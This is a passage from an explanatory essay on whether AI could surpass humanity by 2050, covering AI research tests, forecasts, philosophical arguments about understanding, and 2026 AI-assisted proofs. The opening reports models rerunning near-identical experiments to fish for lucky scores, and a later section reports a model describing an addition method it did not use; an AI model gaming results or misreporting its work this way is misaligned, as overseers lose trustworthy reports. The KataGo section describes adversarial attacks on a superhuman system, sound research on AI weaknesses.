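AI did worse on harder tests. For Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced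 a better score, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

Newer models had probably read about the human method in training but still fell short of its original results. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them.

In July 2026 Peter Kirgis and colleagues set a more open-ended task. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days, $3,000 for running the model and access to chips. The papers' original authors then reviewed what the agents wrote. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says they dropped promising ideas after poor tests and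 then stuck with weak ones. They used less than half of their budget. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample.

Choosing which question to study may be harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models by having them compare pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

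AI now speeds up the parts of research where a score quickly shows what works. It is much weaker at judging which questions and results matter, and an intelligence explosion would need that judgement too. But weak judgement in 2026 is poor evidence about 2035, let alone 2050. These tests all measured models at most a few months old, and the best models on TasteVal went from well below the experts to above them within a year.

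### Slow experiments, slow adoption and deliberate delay

Even a very capable AI researcher has to wait for experiments to finish. Training a large model takes months, and in August the AI Futures Project lowered its probability of rapid acceleration after accounting for the time needed to retrain models with improved algorithms. The wait is longer in other fields. A new drug typically takes ten years or more to go from discovery to approval, so if the second drug depends on results from the first, there is time for only about two by 2050.

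AI can shorten some of these delays by choosing better experiments or simulating them. The remaining delays also slow people down, so they don't prevent a machine from doing better than people. But they may prevent it from meeting DeepMind's threshold, because a machine can't do ten years of work in one if nine of those years are spent waiting for results.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AI will race ahead of humanity. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. Companies and governments take decades to reorganise around such technologies, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that AI can do much better than people at some important tasks. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at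 forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, no amount of computing power will put AI far ahead of people at every task.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They helped run the Kirgis study and present it as a first step towards testing AI on open-ended research, not as proof that AI will never do it.

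The argument that adoption will be slow is convincing for hospitals and courts but much less so for AI companies. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT. Adoption could therefore be fast in AI research and slow nearly everywhere else. In that case, a machine might be able to outperform humanity years before anyone let it run a hospital.

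People could also decide to slow AI down. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could greatly delay its use even if the technical conditions for acceleration hold. A five-year pause starting in 2029 would make a prediction for 2030 fail, but it would leave 16 years before 2050. Governments would have to restrain every leading developer for much longer to rule out a prediction for 2050.

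### What forecasters expect

The largest recent survey was about a lesser milestone than superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers that AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave between 20 April and 11 May. The milestone was a commercially available AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

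The institute asked how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. On the assumption that it happens this century, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

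The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence well before 2050. Jaffe and Sherburn report that its model gives a median date of mid-2030, using settings that the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, chose in August 2026. When they put TasteVal's growth rate into the model, the date moved to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation and not a forecast. The project counts a machine as superintelligent if, at virtually all cognitive tasks, its lead over the best individual people is twice their lead over a typical professional.

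The two groups disagree partly because they were answering different questions. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, without any deliberate slowdown, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to allow for everything that might happen. But the project's milestone is much more demanding, so the real disagreement is wider than 20 years. Much of it concerns the feedback loop. In about half of the simulations with Kokotajlo's settings, AI's improving judgement about research is enough to keep progress accelerating.

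Recent events suggest that the panel has been too cautious. In the spring its members expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks of between three and four hours. METR measured a model at just over three hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. In an earlier report on the same panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these problems, one of which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has already produced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

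The AI Futures Project, by contrast, has overestimated the pace of progress. By its own assessment, AI has advanced 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. Its forecasters Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed back their dates for human-level AI during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026, according to FutureSearch.

An older survey gives a reason to distrust dates of this kind. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 about AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040, and a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within 30 years after that. Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead whenever they are made, and the experts' median of 2050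 was 24 years away when they gave it.

None of these groups forecast when a machine would outperform humanity acting together. Their milestones all compare AI with individual people, so even on the AI Futures Project's early dates, Reading C would be met only later.

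## Whether right answers amount to understanding

Forecasters' milestones all describe what a machine can do. A critic can accept them all, including their predicted dates, and still deny that the machine understands anything. If an AI and a doctor look at the same X-ray and both report a broken wrist, the critic says the doctor knows what a wrist is, while the AI has only produced the right words.

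Critics who say a machine can give right answers without understanding may mean that it lacks something no score could reveal, such as any experience behind its answers. Or they may be predicting that it will fail on questions that differ enough from those in its training. Only that prediction, if true, would limit what AI can achieve by 2050, and the most famous argument in the debate, John Searle's Chinese room, doesn't make it.

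### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to researchers who said that a suitable program could literally understand stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. If a story said that a man got a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, such a program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, even though the story didn't say so.

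John Searle, an American philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the symbols coming in are questions about a story and those going out are answers, as good as a native speaker's. The argument has three premises:

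1. A person who follows a program's rules by hand does everything that a computer does in running it.
2. That person doesn't come to understand Chinese by doing so.
3. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, the person would understand it.

Running a program is therefore never enough for understanding, however good the program is. Searle still thought that machines could think. He regarded the brain as a machine that does, and he thought other materials might have the same power.

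Some critics at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Someone might insist that he now contains a second system that does understand it. Searle replied that the English system includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which.

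Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside a person can understand what the person doesn't. Computers give a reason to doubt this. A laptop can simulate an older computer, and the simulated machine can crash while the laptop runs normally, so what is true of the host need not be true of the system it runs. This doesn't show that the system in the room understands Chinese, and Searle is right that anyone who claims it does needs some reason beyond its correct answers.

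The story also makes the work sound much easier than it would be. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs about 200 billion operations for each token. At one operation a second, the man would need more than 6,000 years per token. People may be confident that someone shuffling cards for an afternoon understands nothing, but it is less clear that their intuitions about a process like this are reliable.

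Researchers at Yale suggested putting the computer in a robot, so that cameras and arms would connect its symbols to real things. Searle imagined himself inside the robot. Some of his symbols would now come from a camera and others would move the arms, but he would see only more symbols. He added that the researchers, by suggesting this, had conceded his main point that understanding takes more than running a program. The concession matters little if the question is about actual machines, since engineers can attach a camera to any of them.

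Searle gave a similar answer to people who proposed simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He said a man could run that simulation with water pipes and valves, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thought the simulation would lack the brain's "causal powers", but he didn't say which ones matter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that anyone who makes this objection must name the missing structure, whether biological, electromagnetic or something else, and explain why a mind needs it. The paper doesn't claim to have shown that computation produces consciousness.

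Whoever is right, Searle stipulates that the room answers every question correctly, so his argument can't show that a machine will do worse than people at anything. It allows for a machine that achieves more than all of humanity without understanding anything.

### Block's lookup table

Another American philosopher, Ned Block, described a much simpler machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks all make sense. They might write that side as Block's Aunt Bertha would speak. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that starts with it and types the next line. After the tester replies, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three sentences so far, and so on.

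This machine would pass any conversation test of up to an hour, and the programmers could make a longer list for a longer test. Yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Hanoch Ben-Yami disagrees about the reason, arguing in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. For instance, it can't discuss this morning's news, though Block points out that an intelligent castaway couldn't either.

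Block gives a rough figure for the length of the list. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500

The programmers can save space by storing only one reply to each thing the tester might say. Only the tester's 50 remarks then vary, so the table needs about (10^15)^50, or 10^750, entries. By the tester's sixth remark, about six minutes into the hour, the table would need 10^90 entries, more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the universe. Even if the tester had to choose from just 50 remarks each time, a full hour would require 50^50, or about 10^85, entries.

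Real systems are tiny by comparison. A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A lookup table of that size couldn't hold replies to all 10^15 possible opening remarks, even at one bit per entry.

A system that can hold such conversations must therefore use the same stored information to answer many different questions, which it can do only if it has captured something those questions have in common. Block quotes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who said that the task of intelligence is to avert the "exponential explosion of search". *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) discusses the related idea that what matters is how fast the required resources grow. Each extra exchange multiplies the size of Block's table by 10^15, while a person can keep talking with the same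 brain.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the ability to give sensible replies. Anyone who adds "without using an enormous table" to that definition has set a condition on how the machine works inside, and Block wanted to prove that such a condition is needed. He seems right about the definition, but the size of the table matters a great deal to people who assess real machines, because they are weighing evidence. No physical system could succeed by using such a table, so doing well on a wide and unpredictable range of questions with limited resources is good evidence of real structure inside.

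The strength of the evidence depends on the test, because a program can pass some tests with simpler tricks than a complete table. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father". His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suspected that a modest table combined with such tricks could do as well as most people in an hour-long test, since people get bored and stop paying attention. A long examination on unfamiliar problems rules out far more of these shortcuts than a short chat or a benchmark whose questions are public.

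### Three things people mean by understanding

By the early 2020s the argument had moved on to language models. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) surveyed both sides in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They cite a poll of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

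Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on different islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and then impersonates one of them. The octopus gets through small talk, but when the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful answer. Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller made a prediction that can be tested, and it has held up poorly. Language models now answer requests like that easily, although they have also read far more about bears and sticks than the octopus could have learned from the cable.

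According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Mitchell and Krakauer concluded that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", and that machines may understand in a different way from people. The word "understanding" has at least three meanings in use, and predicting eclipses illustrates how they differ. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from records showing that similar ones recur about every 18 years. A modern astronomer uses a model of how the Sun, Earth and Moon move. Both can predict the date correctly, but the modern astronomer can do more than that.

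If the Moon were twice as far away, it would look half as wide and could no longer cover the Sun, so there would be no total solar eclipses. The astronomer can work this out from the model, but couldn't from the Babylonian records. Understanding in this sense means having a compact internal model that supports new inferences.

The astronomer can also explain to someone else why eclipses happen, and can apply the same idea to the moons of Jupiter. In this sense, understanding is the ability to explain an idea and transfer it to new cases. *Understanding Understanding* proposes a test that samples questions from a chosen subject and requires good answers overall, with almost no ridiculous ones. The test gives credit for explanations because a correct explanation implies the answers to many related questions.

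Finally, the astronomer consciously experiences grasping what an eclipse is. Searle's argument was about "intentionality", the property of a thought that makes it about something, such as hamburgers or eclipses, and he later tied this property to consciousness. People who reject that link can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes.

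Having one of these abilities doesn't guarantee having the others. Native speakers apply rules of grammar correctly to sentences they have never heard, but many can't state the rules. A student can recite an explanation without being able to use it. Block's table would explain eclipses well, because its programmers would have written a good explanation.

An internal model can also be more or less complete. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a language model connects different appearances of the same thing, such as the Moon's name in English and French, to one internal pattern. At the second, it connects facts about that thing and tracks changes. At the highest, a compact mechanism replaces a list of memorised facts, as a method of addition replaces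 a table of sums. A model can reach the highest level in arithmetic and a lower one elsewhere, and it may use a general method and memorised shortcuts together.

Searle also accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood French less well than English, and German less well than French, but he put a computer's understanding at zero. That is compatible with Beckmann and Queloz's levels of understanding if he meant conscious comprehension and they mean internal models.

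### The abstraction barrier

A newer argument uses a claim about consciousness to predict what AI can do. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that no program can be conscious, however complex. He was speaking for himself, not the company, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

Lerchner argues that people form the concept "red" by experiencing many red things and extracting what those experiences have in common. An algorithm can also group pictures by what they share, but he says that without experience the result is only a dense region in a space of numbers. He also argues that symbols have meaning only because an experiencing being, the "mapmaker", decides what they stand for. The same series of voltages in a chip could represent a melody, the melody played backwards or a list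 of share prices, and nothing in the voltages determines which.

The report by Genewein and colleagues, which Lerchner co-wrote, applies this idea to performance. AI systems learn mainly from human writing, which describes the world in concepts people have already formed. The systems may be able to recombine those concepts but not form new basic ones from raw observations. The report calls this possible limit the "abstraction barrier". If it exists, AI's rapid progress on benchmarks reflects its mastery of what people can already describe and check, and its superiority may come only from speed and memory.

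Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models are, but whose scientific content all predates Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without the concepts of calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

Lerchner's argument about consciousness gives little support to this prediction. He accepts that AI can flawlessly simulate the rules by which people recombine concepts, and he expects very capable machines that feel nothing. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which extends his argument, likewise targets the claim that AI systems can be conscious. Lerchner points out that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no glucose. But a simulated calculator gives real answers, and in science the answers are what count. A machine that found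 a quantity that predicts how objects move would have found something as useful as force, even if it had never felt a push.

The prediction has better support from the history of science. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) separates easy problems, where it is clear from the start what to optimise, from the hard problem of finding new concepts, as in relativity, genetics and the periodic table. The researcher Tom Zahavy makes a similar point in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*. Some of the most successful AI systems for science need an error signal that they can reduce step by step. Einstein had no such signal, because Newton's theory of gravity had passed very precise tests, and astronomers had blamed an undiscovered planet for its one known failure, a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit.

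Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity to describe what may be missing. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing framework, and transformative creativity produces a new framework. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far, including its proofs of new theorems, mostly in the first two kinds. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed testing for transformative creativity by asking whether an AI could find general relativity from the information Einstein had. He said that AI at the time clearly could not.

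The boundary between these kinds of creativity is blurry in mathematics, because people have often solved old problems by inventing concepts. To work out which equations can be solved by a formula, Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group, which mathematicians now use almost everywhere. A new proof may therefore contain a new concept, and someone has to study the proof to find out.

The thought experiment is also unfair to the machine, because no one alive before Newton could have reasoned from the books of the time to general relativity either. Getting from Newton's *Principia* to Einstein's theory took 228 years, the work of many people, and instruments that did not exist at the start. A fairer test would let the machine run experiments and learn from the results over many generations. Nobody can run even the original test properly, because far too little early text survives to train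 a modern model.

Genewein and colleagues suggest two ways around the barrier. One is to run huge numbers of human-level systems together, since the group might outperform human organisations even if no single system could form a new basic concept. A great deal of useful work could be done by combining existing knowledge. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by combining findings from two sets of papers that hardly cited each other. But if computation alone can't produce new concepts, running more copies won't help produce them, because it only adds computation. If a large group could produce one through long trial and error, then the barrier isn't absolute.

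The other way, which seems more promising, is to let AI learn by acting in the world and observing what happens. A system that learns from cameras, instruments and its own experiments doesn't depend on people to divide the world into concepts first. It would still have to test its new concepts against reality, so slow experiments would hold it back, as they do in other research.

Even a barrier that no one could overcome would matter much more for Reading C than for Reading B. Most people learn concepts like force at school and never invent a comparable one. A machine that couldn't invent one either might still outscore everyone alive on every existing test. But humanity as a whole does invent such concepts, so the machine would fall short of humanity in the part of science that depends on them.

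### Which kind of understanding superior intelligence requires

Reading A only adds up computing power, so machines could satisfy it without understanding anything. A machine could also get the top score on one test without understanding, although a score that came from memorised answers is a poor guide to other tasks. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance alone and explicitly leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious. DeepMind's threshold also depends only on results. A proof that computers can't be conscious would settle whether they can suffer, which matters morally, but it would not refute a forecast of superintelligence.

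For a forecast that AI will discover new science to come true, the AI does need an internal model. It can't look up the solution to an unsolved problem, because nobody has written one down. It might find one by blind trial and error if it can check every candidate quickly. But the number of candidates often grows as fast as the number of entries in Block's table, and then only a system that has captured something about how the subject works can narrow the search enough. Reliable success on many such problems would be strong evidence that a system had captured this.

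To exceed humanity at virtually everything, a machine would also have to transfer what it learned to new tasks, because no one could train it separately for every task. It would have to explain things too, because people teach and persuade. A narrower machine could do without explanations. If it designed medicines that worked but could not explain why, it might still outperform the whole pharmaceutical industry, though people would have to test each medicine without knowing what to look for.

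Trying to stop a dangerous AI would also be a contest of this kind. A machine that could predict its opponents' moves and plan around them would have the practical understanding it needed to beat them, even if Searle was right that it didn't really understand anything.

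## Evidence on whether superhuman systems understand what they do

Researchers can test whether a machine has a good internal model of its subject and can apply that model to new cases, without deciding whether the machine is conscious. Board games are a natural place to start because programs have played some of them better than any person for years.

### A blind spot in Go

KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, plays far better than any professional. To find out whether so strong a player could still have a serious weakness, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it, by having that program play a fixed copy of KataGo again and again (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The second program eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played Go badly enough that amateurs could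 beat it easily.

In the winning strategy, KataGo's stones form a ring, which the opponent slowly surrounds. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, although an ordinary club player would see the danger. The strategy could still win even when KataGo took ten million steps of search before each move. A Go player on the research team learned to use the strategy without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

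Someone who understands why surrounded stones live or die can apply the idea to a group of any shape. KataGo had apparently learned something that works for nearly all the shapes in ordinary games but fails for rings. Its developer added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the version of December 2023. The developer then trained KataGo on the newer attacks, and another attacker won 56% of its games against the version of May 2024. The later attacks used different shapes, all of which people find easy to handle.

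The extra training therefore made the weakness harder to exploit without teaching KataGo the general concept. Versions since May 2024 may do better. A similar weakness might help people stop a dangerous AI, but Wang's team found this one by practising against an opponent that never changed, which might not be possible with a hostile machine.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters could learn

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated whether it had learned anything about chess that people didn't know. They looked for patterns in the network's internal numbers that appear only when AlphaZero's play follows a particular idea. They discarded ideas already common in human play and, of the rest, kept only those that a weaker version of the program could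 learn from examples.

Four top grandmasters then looked for the best moves in positions that illustrated these ideas. After studying AlphaZero's choices, they tried new positions of the same kinds, and all four improved. With so few players, some of the gain may have come from practice. But the result would be surprising if AlphaZero's moves came from a mass of unrelated tricks, because the grandmasters would then have had no general idea to apply to the new positions.

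AlphaZero therefore seems to have a compact internal model of chess that in places goes beyond what people knew. It couldn't explain any of these ideas, so the researchers had to extract them and the grandmasters had to work out their meaning from examples. KataGo's design is close to AlphaZero's, so systems of the same kind can have both advanced ideas and elementary gaps.

### Definitions that models can't use

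Language models can put ideas into words, and people usually take a good definition as a sign of understanding. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether this inference holds for machines in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, recognise examples of each, write new examples and edit existing ones.

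The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly. This "potemkin rate", named after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great, averaged 55% for recognising examples and 40% for writing and editing them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, but then completed one with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised the mistake.

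In a further analysis, a model first had to define the concept and classify some examples correctly. It then counted as understanding the concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. This standard is strict, because someone who gets 90% of such questions right will get ten in a row only 35% of the time.

All seven models are several generations old, so today's rates may be much lower. The best models of 2026 use mathematical definitions correctly throughout very long proofs. But related gaps remain outside mathematics, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's difficulty working out what users want.

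### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also predict well without finding the underlying law, as Babylonian astronomers did with eclipses. For the 2025 paper *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It learned to predict a planet's next position very accurately.

They then asked whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is

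F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They gave the model some further training to predict forces, and used software to search for the formula that best described its answers. The formula made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different set of solar systems. The model had apparently learned many local rules for continuing an orbit instead of one law that covers them all.

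Leading language models of 2025 did little better when Vafa's team gave them a sample of forces and asked for the rest, even though they could all recite Newton's law. Judging by the best scores on ARC-AGI-3, their successors are much better at inferring hidden rules, but the rules of the games in that test are far simpler than the laws of physics.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple researchers reached a more sweeping conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They used puzzles that they could make steadily harder to test models that reason at length before answering. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

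"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. The models did well on small stacks but failed almost completely at around ten disks. They also began to reason less as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them an algorithm for solving the puzzle didn't help. The paper treats this as evidence that the models weren't following a general procedure.

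In a rebuttal published that month, Alex Lawsen pointed out that the test required models to write out every move, so the longest solutions exceeded their output limits. When he asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, models wrote a correct one. He also noticed that Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

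Small slips might explain the failures at ten disks. Output limits don't, because the solution has only 1,023 moves. A player who makes one mistake in every 200 moves has a 28% chance of a perfect solution with eight disks (0.995²⁵⁵), but only a 0.6% chance with ten (0.995¹⁰²³). The score would collapse even though the player knew the method and was equally reliable throughout. Slips don't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

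In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They had several copies of a small model vote on each move to catch errors. People had supplied the strategy, so this showed reliable execution rather than discovery. Given this result and the many software tasks lasting a day or more that models now complete, little of Apple's broader conclusion still holds for the systems of 2026.

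### Steps inside a model

Interpretability researchers look at a network's internal activity instead of judging the network by its answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined, among other things, whether Claude 3.5 Haiku worked through intermediate steps or had only memorised answers.

Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and they found activity representing Texas before it answered. When they replaced that activity with the pattern for California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate step to reach its answer, since changing the state it represented changed the answer to the new state's capital.

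The same study found that the model couldn't report the method it used for addition. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the total and another to find the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

The researchers got a satisfying account from their tools for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they can't say how much of the model's behaviour depends on steps like these. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model from 2024. Larger successors can probably still combine two facts, but that doesn't show whether they describe their own methods any better.

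### What the machines proved in autumn 2026

All these experiments used problems whose answers people already knew. Open problems in mathematics provide a harder test.

The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859. Prime numbers become rarer in a predictable way on average, and the hypothesis limits how far the true count can differ from the prediction. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof also covers a generalised version about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

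He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts a step only if it follows from basic axioms and earlier steps (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). Two independently written kernels had accepted the proof by the next day, according to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted that version.

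The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of Riemann's zeta function all have a real part of exactly 1/2. A zero with real part β adds a wave to the count of primes up to x, and the wave's height grows roughly as x^β. If β were 0.6, the wave would be about 10^60 high when x reached 10^100, while the hypothesis allows only about 10^50. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains that the proof, in outline, bounds a weighted sum over primes by little more than √x, along stretches that begin as far out as one likes. Any wave with β above 1/2 would exceed that bound, so no such zero exists. Because the zeros come in mirror pairs around 1/2, none has β below 1/2 either.

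In October an OpenAI model proved that pure Yang–Mills theory, which has force carriers but no matter, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the strong nuclear force. A committee of five physicists checked whether the theorem in the roughly one million lines of Lean code was the one OpenAI had announced. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the Lean theorem was at first slightly too weak, so they devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. The other part of this Millennium Prize problem, about why the theory has no massless particles, was still open in late November.

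A third result settled how fast a computer can multiply two large n × n matrices (tables of numbers). The school method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, others had reduced it to 2.371 by 2024, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. An OpenAI model proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is at least 500 million, compared with a trillion multiplications for the school method. The Lean proof covers methods that don't use division.

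### Whether the proofs contain new concepts

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Based on mathematicians' work so far, the proof looks more like a new connection. Many of its tools come from the existing literature. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that the proof takes ideas from the Weil conjectures, a related set of problems that mathematicians had solved by 1974, and adapts them to whole numbers.

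One step in the proof may be more original. It builds a chain of about √x "theta lifts", known operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge credits Claude with the chain's length. Mathematicians had used theta lifts for decades, but such long chains are an unusual way to get information about primes.

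Experts seem more hesitant than divided. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said OpenAI's proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis contained familiar ideas that people "had toyed with", but at first glance he thought Alpöge and Claude's proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was a deep conceptual breakthrough. Both spoke to Hindustan Times for *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

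The Yang–Mills proof is the clearest case of an AI finishing work that people had started. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Douglas and colleagues add that the submission doesn't properly credit the earlier work. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, is harsher, though he objects to the theorem's value rather than the proof's validity. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* he sees few of the new ideas that the subject needs, and in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he argues that the official problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof.

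The matrix result has the best claim to a new method. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the central open question of his field. The argument links matrix multiplication to checking a list for repeated entries. If matrices were easier to multiply than the theorem allows, lists could be checked by impossibly small circuits.

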